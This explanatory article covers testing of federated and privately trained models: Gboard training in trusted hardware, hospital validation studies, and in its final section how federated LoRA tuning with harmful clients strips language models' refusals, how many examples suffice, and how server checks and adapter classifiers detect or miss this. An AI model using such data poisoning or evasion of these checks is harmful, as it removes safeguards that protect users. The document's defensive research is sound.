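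Rare failures can disappear from the results. When developers don't list the categories in advance, the system leaves out those with very few records, because even the name of a rare category could reveal something about one person. Listing the failures of interest beforehand would be better for testing, because the program could then report a noisy count for each one.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

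All of these protections depend on the chips. The first version of Eichner and colleagues' design did not cover attacks that use physical tampering, processor flaws, or side channels, which leak information through how a program runs. For example, an operator who can't read a transcript may still learn something about it from how long the language model takes to process it.

Recent research suggests that these are practical concerns. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) warns that side channels can reveal private information from programs in AMD's TEEs. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in Intel's TEEs and notes that chip makers' customers usually have to deal with it. Google researchers worked on both papers.

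Other attacks affect the program or the attestation. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw in several generations of AMD processors that could let an attacker interfere with protected programs. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another AMD flaw in April 2026 that let a malicious cloud operator read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Google's access policies can require a minimum security version of the chip's firmware, which would keep data away from machines without the latest fixes.

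Some weaknesses may never be fixed. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that researchers had broken the encryption of data in memory by attaching equipment to a server. AMD didn't plan to fix the problem, because it doesn't claim that its technology can withstand physical attacks. The attack requires physical access to the machines, which a data centre's owner has.

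Eichner and colleagues argue that users' data remain private as long as the chips work as promised or nobody on Google's side exploits their flaws. This is better than depending on Google alone. But if the chips have a serious flaw, users must trust Google not to exploit it. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip makers don't collude with Google.

Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more side channels. Their new system for statistics therefore encrypts phones' answers so that even the TEE has access only to the total. That works for adding up numbers, but Gboard's training program has to decrypt individual examples, so it lacks this second layer of protection.

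A leak of private data wouldn't make Google's own test results wrong. A forged attestation could matter more to a regulator who relied on attestation to confirm that Google had run a particular test.

Speed is a further obstacle for larger models. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, found that training language models entirely in TEEs without graphics processors took 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on graphics processors. Their alternative runs the heavy computation on unprotected graphics processors, while a TEE adds the noise and rechecks a random sample of the calculations. This added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. It would catch a company that cheated often, but might miss occasional cheating, which brought little benefit in the attacks they tried. The method could help a regulator check a privacy claim, but it couldn't replace Google's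 system because it doesn't hide data from the company doing the training.

### Who reads the public log

A phone can check that a policy is in the log, but not whether the policy is adequate. If an engineer wrote a program that added too little noise, phones could still upload data to it. Eichner and colleagues respond that outsiders could detect the mistake, though this depends on someone checking.

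Van Overveldt and Ramage published a guide to inspecting the records and invited outside researchers to do so. Google also links to a public review of Private AI Compute, Google's protected service for running large models, by the security company NCC Group. That system is related, but the review doesn't establish that the keyboard training programs are sound. Daly and colleagues explain what auditors can check in the training system but don't report findings from an outside audit.

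Checking matters because noise can make a model worse, so companies have a reason to add less noise than they claim. Ge and colleagues cite a recent report that one component of Apple's differential privacy software was running with the protection turned off.

Even a careful reader of the log would learn more about privacy than about the quality of the tests, because code and settings that a program loads while running don't have to be public if the privacy guarantee holds whatever they contain. An outsider might be able to confirm that a test added enough noise without knowing which model Google tested or how it scored the answers. Google could partly solve this by having the program publish a fingerprint of the model with each score.

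### Is this still federated learning?

Training inside protected servers isn't federated learning under the 2019 definition, because the training examples now leave the phone, even though Google can't read them. As recently as 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* described Gboard's system as keeping typed text on users' devices.

Google designed the new system to meet the 2024 definition, which Daly and colleagues based on clients' control over their data. They argued that the company never sees an individual's information under either the old approach or the new one. Under the old one, users couldn't check what the server did with their updates, and in early systems a dishonest operator could have learned private details from those updates.

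The older definition still captures a real difference, because a fault in a server's TEE can't expose typed text that never leaves the phone. Model updates can leak information too, but they are not the text itself. Someone who agreed to federated learning because their messages would stay on their phone could reasonably object to the change, however well Google protects the uploads.

The new system also falls short of some goals that Google's researchers set in 2024. They wanted to ensure that users can read a plain summary of each use of their data, choose which uses to allow, and withdraw access immediately or within a short time. The 2026 paper describes a general opt-out, public code and keys that expire, but most users would find the code hard to read, and users can't verify that the keys expire.

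The researchers acknowledged in 2024 that the term "federated learning" gives too little information about a system's privacy. It also gives too little information for testing, because a tester would need to know whether the data are on phones or on a server, which programs may use them, and when the keys expire.

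## How is a model trained across hospitals tested before clinical use?

Testing before deployment is most practical when the clients are a few known hospitals, because their staff can open a patient's record and see what the model got wrong. Contracts can also require the hospitals to run the tests. The engineers normally freeze the model first, as in arrangement A. Each participating hospital then tests the model on patients whose data it kept out of training. Hospitals that contributed no training data test it next, a step called external validation. Two large studies from 2021 and 2022 show how this works and what its limits are.

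### Predicting who will need oxygen

In 2020, twenty institutions on four continents trained EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen support an emergency patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need after 24 and 72 hours. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes the project. The chip maker NVIDIA organised it, and many of the authors worked there and owned its stock.

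EXAM combines a chest X-ray with about 20 facts from the patient's record, such as vital signs, blood tests and age, and gives a score between 0 and 1. In the training data, a patient who breathed ordinary air counted as 0, one on a ventilator as 0.75 and one who died as 1. Two lower levels of oxygen support had scores between 0 and 0.75.

The institutions prepared 16,148 cases. Each used 70% of its cases for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model and 20% for the final test. Training ran for 200 rounds. After each round, the institutions sent the server the model's scores on the 10% set, and the server used the average to pick the best version.

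The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who needed a certain level of support than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. They averaged the AUC over three levels of support and compared EXAM with models each hospital had trained alone.

| Prediction | One hospital's model, tested on its own patients | One hospital's model, tested across hospitals | EXAM |
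|---|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 0.795 | 0.667 | 0.920 |
| After 72 hours | 0.760 | 0.669 | 0.899 |

For the 24-hour prediction, Dayan and colleagues report relative improvements of 16% and 38%, which correspond to AUC differences of 0.125 and 0.253. The table also shows that a single hospital's model can perform much worse on patients from elsewhere, since its AUC fell by about 0.13 when other hospitals' patients were included.

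The researchers then ran EXAM, without retraining it, at three Massachusetts hospitals that had contributed no training data. It scored 0.944 for 24 hours and 0.924 for 72 hours, better than its average at the hospitals that trained it. At the largest of the three, Cooley Dickinson Hospital, they set it to flag patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours. It flagged 95.0% of these patients and correctly left 88.2% of the others unflagged.

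This is good evidence, but the three hospitals weren't far removed from the training group. They shared an ethics board with six of the institutions that trained the model. Their patients differed from those at the training sites, but the result is still better evidence about another hospital in Massachusetts than about one in Nairobi. When the study came out, no regulator had approved EXAM, and the researchers planned to test it on new patients as they arrived.

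### Outlining brain tumours

The Federated Tumor Segmentation study had a harder task, outlining glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans. Its model marks the enhancing tumour, the tumour core (which matters to surgeons) and the whole tumour (which matters for radiotherapy). Experts had to draw the correct outlines following a detailed protocol, whereas EXAM's labels came from hospital records.

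The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\times\text{overlap}}{\text{model's region}+\text{expert's region}}$$

If the model marks 100 cubic millimetres, the expert marks 80 and they agree on 72, the score is 144/180, or 0.8.

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report a total of 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 patients. These totals include the patients the researchers kept for testing:

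- Public data on 231 patients from 16 sites produced a starting model.
- Another 49 sites, with 5,493 patients, joined the federated training. Each kept a fifth of its patients for testing.
- Six further sites, with 590 patients, took no part in training.

The next table shows the starting model's score at the participating sites and how much the final model improved on it. The chart of results for the outside sites covers 518 patients rather than 590.

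| Region | Starting model's Dice score | Improvement at participating sites | Improvement at outside sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

If these percentages are relative, as they are in the EXAM study, the score for the tumour core at participating sites rose to about 0.82. The improvement for the whole tumour is 23% in the paper's abstract but 16% in its results.

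The comparison shows that a model trained on thousands of patients beat one trained on 231, but not that the project needed all its sites. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites, did about as well as the final one on a set of outside patients. A combination of four models that the largest sites had trained separately also did about as well, although each had started from the public model and so had already benefited from other hospitals' data.

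Pati and colleagues also used outside patients to compare ten candidates for the final model: five single models and five sets of three models. The candidates differed by less than 3%, so choosing among them can't explain much of the improvement. But a strict external validation would use the outside patients only once, after the researchers had chosen the final model.

### Why an outside hospital is a better test

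A model can learn a hospital's habits instead of the disease. Suppose one hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. The model may learn to recognise the machine's images and predict that those patients will need a ventilator. It would do well on new patients at the same hospital, where staff still use the machine this way, but badly at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. Pooling test results from all the participating hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model has trained on the habits of every one of them.

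*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, a 2025 paper on a competition for brain tumour models, describes models' worse performance in unfamiliar hospitals, with different scanners and patients, as an open challenge. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation study, the improvement for two of the three tumour regions was smaller at the outside sites.

EXAM scored higher at the outside hospitals, so external scores aren't always lower. A score depends partly on how easy the patients are to tell apart. One favourable result is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital, and it is better to test at several hospitals that differ from each other.

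If no outside hospital is available, engineers can repeat the training, leaving out a different hospital each time and testing the resulting model at that hospital. For 20 hospitals this means 20 extra training runs, which would have been feasible for EXAM, since the researchers carried out 140 runs in about three months. However, each run produces a slightly different model, so this tests the training method rather than the release candidate.

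### Sending the model to the hospitals

External validation normally requires hospitals to share patient data or set up a test themselves. MedPerf, a free software platform, lets them run a standard test on their own computers. In *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) divide control among four roles.

| Role | Who might fill it | What they control |
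|---|---|---|
| Benchmark committee | Regulators, doctors, patients' representatives | The medical task, labelling rules and measures, and which models and hospitals take part |
| Data owner | A hospital | Its patients' data, whether to run a model and whether to send the scores |
| Model owner | A company or research group | The model, and whether to share its results more widely if the committee allows it |
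| Platform provider | MLCommons, the non-profit body behind MedPerf | User accounts, requests to hospitals and the collection of results |

A hospital first runs a program that converts its data to the agreed format and checks them for errors. It then downloads and runs the model, and another program compares the predictions with the hospital's labels. Staff look at the scores and decide whether to upload them. This is the same federated evaluation used on phones, except that people check each stage.

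MedPerf's largest use was in the brain tumour competition, where 32 hospitals tested 41 models. Smaller pilots tested models for outlining brain tumours, outlining the pancreas and recognising the stages of an operation on video. The first two used only public data, with each source standing in for a hospital, while the third used private videos. The pilots show that the software can handle different medical tasks, but they don't show that any of the models is ready for patients.

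Users complained that MedPerf provided so little information about the data sets that administrators had to check by hand whether a model and a data set were compatible. They also said that its minimal error records made faults harder to trace and that its instructions were inadequate. The developers have since rewritten the instructions.

Letting hospitals approve the release of their scores protects patients, but it could distort the results. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at eight hospitals and 60% accurate at two. If those two withhold their scores, the average of the published scores rises from 84% to 90%. A committee could guard against this by asking hospitals to commit in advance to releasing their scores and by publishing how many withheld them.

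### When the labels are wrong

A hospital's score measures how well the model agrees with the hospital's own labels, so errors in those labels can make even a correctly calculated score misleading. In the brain tumour study, the model did unusually badly at one site, Site 48. The researchers found mistaken outlines in a small sample of scans that the site had shared, so the model may have been right in some cases where the test counted it as wrong.

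Pati and colleagues could correct labelling errors during training only if the errors clearly lowered the overall score. They found subtler errors, including those at Site 48, afterwards by looking for sites with low scores. Site 48 had only 46 patients and seems to have done little damage to the shared model, but nobody knows how much better the model would have been without its errors. The researchers recommend automatically warning a site to inspect its own scans when its score is low.

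Even careful experts disagree about where a tumour ends. Pati and colleagues cite variation of 20% when the same expert outlines a tumour twice and 28% between experts. Once a model's disagreement with expert outlines falls within that range, a higher score may mean only that it has learned how one group outlines tumours.

EXAM's labels had a different problem because they recorded the oxygen that patients received, which isn't always what they needed. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution. A model could score well by predicting this practice, then overestimate patients' needs at a hospital that gave oxygen more sparingly. Comparing hospitals' scores wouldn't reveal this unless someone also asked how each hospital decided on treatment.

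### What practitioners report

For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025. Ten worked for organisations that provide federated learning systems, seven were researchers, and four came from organisations that own data (two in health care and two in finance). The study therefore reflects the views of people who build these systems more than those of hospitals.

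Respondents said there were no agreed standards for evaluation. Their clients often wanted proof that a federated model was as good as one trained on pooled data. But the laws that stop organisations from pooling their data can also stop them from training a pooled model for comparison. Developers instead tested their systems on public or artificial data. In one fraud detection project, the partner company wouldn't even reveal its fraud rate, so the researchers used typical industry figures.

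Debugging was difficult because developers usually had little access to a partner's computers. One respondent, who said that some hospitals' IT departments refused to grant administrator rights, expected that researchers would have to visit in person. Both respondents from health care organisations also said it was hard to trust results from elsewhere, even when no error had appeared. A program can read the wrong column of a table and still finish normally. Some developers therefore provide tools for catching silent errors, and test environments where a hospital can try the software on made-up records.

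All the projects ran under contracts, which can specify what data each partner must supply and the penalties for breaking the agreement, but they aren't a way to detect unnoticed mistakes.

A respondent from finance said that a model has to be monitored after approval because it may meet a target in testing and then miss it in use. The same applies in hospitals, where a new scanner, a new treatment or a different mix of patients can make an old test result unreliable even if the model hasn't changed.

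Published studies of a model don't show whether doctors use it in everyday care. Kuo and colleagues describe the adoption of federated learning between organisations as limited. They list 11 respondents at the production stage, six of them in health care. That category includes work such as drug discovery, so these systems don't necessarily guide patients' treatment.

### Small hospitals and late arrivals

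*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026) applied federated learning to anal cancer, a rare disease whose patients are scattered among many hospitals.

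Small hospitals thus have the most to gain from a shared model but are the least able to check it. The smallest hospital in the Brazilian study had 86 patients. If it kept a fifth for testing, it would have about 17 test patients, and perhaps only a few of those would have died.

A hospital with few severe cases can't measure precisely how often a model catches them. If the model catches 19 of the 20 patients who go on to need a ventilator, its measured success rate is 95%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. If it caught 190 out of 200, the interval would be 91% to 98%. One of EXAM's training sites had only two severe cases in its test, and one of the outside hospitals had no patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, so it couldn't measure the model's success rate for such patients. A hospital can add older records to its test set, but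 these may reflect treatments it no longer uses.

A hospital that adopts the model later should test it on its own patients before using it, even if the earlier external validation went well. Suppose EXAM flags 95% of the patients who will need a ventilator or die and correctly rules out 88.2% of the others, as it did at Cooley Dickinson. The table shows what would happen at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

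| Patients who will need a ventilator or die | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 106 | 47% |
| 20 | 19 | 116 | 14% |

The model distinguishes the sickest patients from the others equally well at both hospitals, but doctors at the second would see six false alarms for every correct warning. They might raise the warning threshold, which would miss more of the sickest patients, or decide not to use the model.

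If the new hospital then contributes data to another round of training, the new release candidate needs its own tests, and the hospital no longer counts as an outside site. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the hospital could instead adapt the existing model to its own patients. This would be arrangement B, but a hospital with enough labelled cases and trained staff could test its adapted copy before any doctor relied on it.

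## Can a language model tuned on many users' private data be checked for safety?

The shared model can be checked. After every round of federated tuning, the server holds a complete copy and can run any standard safety test on it without seeing private data. These tests are necessary because tuning can undo a language model's training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes with as few as ten examples. The versions that clients adapt and keep for themselves are much harder to check.

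### How clients tune a shared language model

Most projects adapt a language model that has already been trained. In *Foundational Models and Federated Learning*, Hatfaludi and Serban (2025) reviewed more than 250 articles on combining federated learning with large general-purpose models. They noticed a slight shift from training such models to customising them, probably because training had become more expensive and LoRA had made customising cheaper.

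LoRA's correction to a layer's frozen parameters, $W_0$, is the product of two small tables, called factors:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

$B$ starts with zeros everywhere, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

In the simplest form of federated tuning, all clients already have the same frozen base model, and a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current factors to some of the clients.
2. Each client trains the factors on its own text and leaves the base alone.
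3. The clients return their factors, but not their text.
4. The server averages the $A$ factors and, separately, the $B$ factors.
5. The base model plus the averaged adapter becomes the new global model.

The adapters are small enough to send easily. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with adapters of 3.41 million parameters, or about 14 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. But training still needed 20.6 GB of graphics memory because each client has to run the whole base model, so the clients in such a project are more likely to be companies or hospitals than phones.

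### Why averaging the factors changes the result

Averaging the two factors separately doesn't average the adapters' effects. Suppose each factor is a single number. One client's factors are 1 and 1, so its adapter adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the base. Another client's factors are 3 and 3, so its adapter adds 9. The average effect is 5, but the averaged factors are 2 and 2, which add 4.

The missing amount depends on how far the clients' factors are from the average:

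$$\frac1k\sum_i B_iA_i-\bar B\bar A=\frac1k\sum_i(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)$$

Here $k$ is the number of clients, and $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ are the averaged factors. In the example, the right-hand side is the average of (−1) × (−1) and 1 × 1, which is 1. If all the clients returned the same factors, the error would be zero. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CFLoRA* that the error grows when clients' data differ more and can grow when clients train longer between rounds.

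In *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) measured how much accuracy is lost by averaging the factors separately. They divided a collection of commonsense questions at random among three clients and tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 86.4% with ordinary tuning on the pooled data and 83.6% with the factors averaged separately. The clients had similar data in this test, so the loss might be larger among clients with different kinds of text.

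Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid the error.

| Method | How it combines adapters | Exact? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA-LoRA | Freezes $A$ and averages only $B$ | Yes | The adapter can learn less |
| RoLoRA | Trains $A$ and $B$ in alternate rounds | Yes | The factors can't adapt to each other within a round |
| FedEx-LoRA | Averages both factors, then adds the missing amount to the base | Yes | The base changes every round |
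| FlexLoRA | Averages the products, then compresses the result | No | Compression loses some information |
| CFLoRA | Trains part of each factor | Yes | Only half the adapter's parameters change in a round |

On commonsense questions, FedEx-LoRA almost matched ordinary tuning, with 86.0% accuracy, while FFA-LoRA reached 77.4%. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) applies FlexLoRA's approach to a medical image model. With four clients, the average of the products can need an adapter four times as large as each client's, so the server keeps only the most important parts of the average.

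CFLoRA can average adapters exactly because clients train only one of the two numbers in each product per round. Suppose an adapter adds $b_1a_1+b_2a_2$, and all the clients train $b_1$ and $a_2$ this round while $a_1$ and $b_2$ stay at 1. One client ends with $b_1=a_2=1$ and adds 2. Another ends with $b_1=a_2=3$ and adds 6. The server averages $b_1$ and $a_2$ to 2 each, so the combined adapter adds 4, which is the average of 2 and 6. The server changes which numbers it freezes from round to round, so every part of the adapter gets a chance to train.

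The choice of method affects what testers need to keep. With FedEx-LoRA, an adapter from round 60 works properly only with the base from the same round, so testers have to save both. The server also needs the average of the products of each client's adapter factors. It can calculate this from the individual adapters, but secure aggregation would hide them. FFA-LoRA and CFLoRA need only averages of the factors, so they can work with secure aggregation.

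Even an exact average of the clients' adapters produces a model that no client has run. In the original example, the clients' adapters add 1 and 9, and the combined adapter adds either 4 or 5. Averaging the parameters exactly may not average the behaviour, so the global model needs its own safety test because it may fail even if each adapter passed.

### How tuning can weaken refusals

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, is the best-known warning that later tuning can undo this training. Their attacks needed only 10 to 100 training examples. Tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets also weakened refusals, though less severely.

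Later studies have found the same problem in newer models. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports how often seven models complied with harmful requests after LoRA tuning on small numbers of harmless examples.

| Model | Before tuning | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
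| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are open models from 2024, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The results also don't show that every set of ten harmless documents would have this effect. An example can be harmless in itself and still teach a model to go along with whatever the user asks.

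Tuning on everyday tasks has made models less safe in some tests but not in others. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B became easier to misuse after tuning on school maths problems, film reviews or computer code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems made both substantially less safe, though tuning on harmful examples did more damage. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmless LoRA tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When 5% of the training examples were harmful questions with harmful answers, the refusal rates of the Llama model and a Qwen model fell to 4–6%.

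It is therefore hard to predict from the data alone whether tuning will make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed explanations for why this can happen. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin "I can't help with that" might stop doing so after training on examples that all begin by answering the question. Another is that safety depends on a small share of the parameters, which tuning for another task can disturb.

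None of these experiments used federated learning, but they are relevant to federated tuning because each client does the same kind of training on its own data. Engineers running a federated server also can't look through the examples before training, as they could if they tuned the model centrally.

### Tests with several clients

Tao and colleagues measured safety after federated tuning. They simulated ten clients with 500 conversations each and trained for 100 rounds, with three clients in each round. The harmless clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The harmful clients' data paired dangerous requests with answers that complied.

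The researchers then gave the global model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test. They scored the answers by matching patterns in the text, by asking a language model to judge whether each was safe, and by using a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The table shows the share of safe answers for Llama 3.1 8B according to pattern matching and the judge model.

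| Harmful clients | LMSYS-Chat, pattern matching | LMSYS-Chat, model as judge | WildChat, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 76% | 54% |
| 20% | 61% | 21% | 11% |
| 30% | 52% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 46% | 8% | 5% |

When two of the ten clients were harmful, the judge rated most answers unsafe. That share is much larger than Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for a phone service, but it could occur in a project with ten companies. A company could be a harmful client unintentionally, for example by contributing its chatbot's old conversations without noticing that the chatbot had often answered requests it should have refused.

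The measured safety also depends on the scoring method. With five harmful clients, pattern matching rated 46% of the answers safe, while the judge rated only 8% safe. Reporting only the higher figure would be misleading.

Even with no harmful clients, the model gave far fewer safe answers after training on WildChat than on LMSYS-Chat, so the choice of ordinary conversations can make a large difference. The comparison doesn't show how much safety the model lost, because it leaves out the model's score before tuning.

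*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with a similar design, using Llama 2 7B. With LMSYS-Chat and 30% harmful clients, safe answers fell from 66% to 26%. Because the researchers started from the version of Llama 2 without chat training, their results show that harmful clients can stop a model from learning to refuse, but not that they can remove refusals it has already learned.

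### The argument about silent failures

Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that federated tuning creates a distinct kind of problem, which they call silent failures. A model's behaviour gets worse, but the change is hard to detect because federated learning hides the clients' data, outputs and individual updates. A model could keep doing its main task well while becoming less safe or less fair.

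Oh and Bui describe six silent failures. To find out whether existing tests cover them, they examined twelve benchmarks, six made for federated learning and six for models that testers can access directly. They rated whether each benchmark measures each failure directly, partly or not at all. The table shows the number of benchmarks with each rating.

| Failure | What happens | Federated benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
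|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | The gap between demographic groups widens | 3 partly | 3 directly, 1 partly |
| Confidence miscalibration | The model sounds more certain than its accuracy justifies | None | 2 directly |
| Fairness collapse | The model serves some clients much better than others | 1 directly, 3 partly | 1 partly |
| Adaptation misalignment | Training on a narrow local task damages general skills or safety | 1 directly, 1 partly | None |
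| Out-of-domain degradation | The model gets worse at subjects outside a client's own data | 5 partly | 2 directly, 2 partly |
| Alignment erosion | Refusals and other intended behaviour weaken over many rounds | 1 partly | 4 directly, 1 partly |

FedLLM-Bench, which tests federated tuning of language models, had the broadest coverage of the federated benchmarks. Oh and Bui rated it as directly measuring adaptation misalignment and partly measuring every other failure except miscalibration. They also discuss FlowerTune, a 2025 benchmark for federated tuning in several subject areas, which wasn't among the twelve benchmarks they rated. They consider it a strong basis for comparing systems, but say it doesn't yet make fairness, calibration or unfamiliar data central.

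Oh and Bui acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements, and another reviewer might reasonably change some of them. They also report no new experiments. They give reasons to expect silent failures and identify gaps in the available tests, but don't measure how often the failures occur or how often developers miss them.

### What the server can detect

The usual safety benchmarks can be run on the global model, although Oh and Bui argue that these benchmarks need a kind of access that federated privacy rules out. To test how a model responds to harmful requests, a tester needs the model, not its training data, and the server has the model's full parameters. Tao et al. and Ye et al. both ran AdvBench in the usual way on models trained by federated learning.

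Alignment erosion in the global model is therefore detectable. Oh and Bui warn that small losses can build up over many rounds. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests at the start and loses 0.2% of its current refusal rate in each round. After 100 rounds, the rate is

$$0.98\times0.998^{100}\approx0.80$$

A model that complies with one harmful request in five instead of one in fifty would clearly fail a test before release. Engineers could notice the problem much sooner if they compared each new version with the original model. The loss in a single round is only 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.6 points for a score based on 500 requests. By round 20, the total loss would be nearly 4 points, about three times the sampling error of the comparison.

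The argument is stronger for failures that depend on clients' own data. A model's confidence may be reasonable on public medical questions, but the model may confidently misread abbreviations used at one hospital, and the server has no examples of these. The server would also need results from the clients to know whether the model works much worse for some of them than for others, and an average could hide the difference.

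Testing on the server reveals the least when clients use their own adapters instead of the global one. If nine clients' adapters still refuse harmful requests and one client's doesn't, the combined model may pass every test while that client's users get unsafe answers. This problem wouldn't arise if all the clients switched to the global model, because their separate adapters would then be only a step in training.

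In some methods, the server never receives a complete personal adapter. Ma and colleagues describe FedSA-LoRA, in which each client shares one factor of its adapter and keeps the other private. If the shared factor is 2 and two clients' private factors are 1 and 3, multiplying the factors gives adapters that add 2 and 6 to the base model. The server receives only the 2, so it can't run either client's model on test questions.

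Even with a copy of a client's adapter, the server's operator wouldn't know what that client's users ask. The operator could test the adapter on standard harmful requests but might miss a failure that appears only in long conversations about the client's specialised work.

### Adding safety examples at the server

The server can train the combined model on safety examples after the clients have finished. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,000 examples, some pairing harmful requests with safe answers and others pairing ordinary requests with helpful answers. They tried examples from an existing data set, from another language model, and from the tuned model itself. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged safe.

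| Model | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful clients | 66% | 43% |
| 30% harmful clients | 26% | 12% |
| Then trained on existing examples | 44% | 18% |
| Then trained on examples from another model | 84% | 82% |
| Then trained on its own examples | 73% | 58% |

When the examples came from another model, the repaired models were safer than models trained without any harmful clients. The method also worked in simulations with more clients. With LMSYS-Chat, it raised the share of safe answers from 11% to 81% with 50 clients and from 9% to 82% with 100.

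On a general test of helpfulness, the score rose from 4.14 to 4.23 for LMSYS-Chat and fell from 4.54 to 4.33 for WildChat. This test would detect a model that refused everything, but it might miss one that started refusing a pharmacist's legitimate questions about poisons. The extra training produces a new model, so engineers have to repeat their other tests before releasing it.

Another approach is to mix safety examples into the training data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that this reduces the loss of safety. It also considers keeping the tuned parameters close to those of the original model. According to *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), this restriction fails against harmful data if it is weak and prevents the model from learning its new task well if it is strong.

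A method called SaLoRA restricts the adapter's effect on the parts of the model most important for safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that the Llama model's refusal rate after harmless tuning was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. But when 5% of the tuning examples were harmful, refusal rates were only 12% to 16%. In a federated project, clients would also have to apply the restriction themselves, and a malicious client could leave it out.

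### Checking each round

Engineers can test the global model after every round and return to an earlier version if its safety falls too far. Saving 100 of the adapters that Tao and colleagues used would take only about 1.4 GB. Running 500 harmful requests after each of 100 rounds would mean scoring 50,000 answers, which an automatic judge could do. The engineers should base the final decision on new requests, because repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on the same requests favours one that happens to do well on them.

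Such a test shows that a round made the model less safe, but not which client was responsible. Tao and colleagues tried to identify the responsible clients by examining each client's adapter. Before federated training, they trained a simple classifier to recognise adapters tuned on harmful examples. During training, the server gave less weight to suspicious clients and skipped a round if nearly all its clients looked suspicious.

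In the most successful version, each client also trained a second adapter used only for inspection. When 30% of clients were harmful, 77% of answers were safe, compared with 15% for plain averaging and 11% for a trimmed mean. This result was about as good as training with no harmful clients. The extra adapter doubled the graphics memory required but added only about 3% to the training time.

Ye and colleagues found that harmful adapters didn't stand out when they compared the clients with one another. Training a model to answer ordinary questions and training it to answer dangerous ones both reward direct, detailed answers. Tao and colleagues had an advantage because they could train their classifier on labelled examples of harmful adapters from the same data sets. The classifier might do less well against harmful data of a different kind.

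The classifier also has practical limits. Clients must start with the same random adapter the researchers used to train it, and it may not work for a different base model. A dishonest client could train the inspection adapter on harmless data. The server also has to see each client's adapter, which secure aggregation would prevent.

### Tests run by the clients

Clients can test their own adapters without sharing the adapters or their data. The server sends every client the same 200 harmful requests and a program that judges the answers. Each client reports 1 if its model refuses fewer than 180 requests, and 0 otherwise. With secure aggregation, the server can then count the unsafe models without learning which clients have them.

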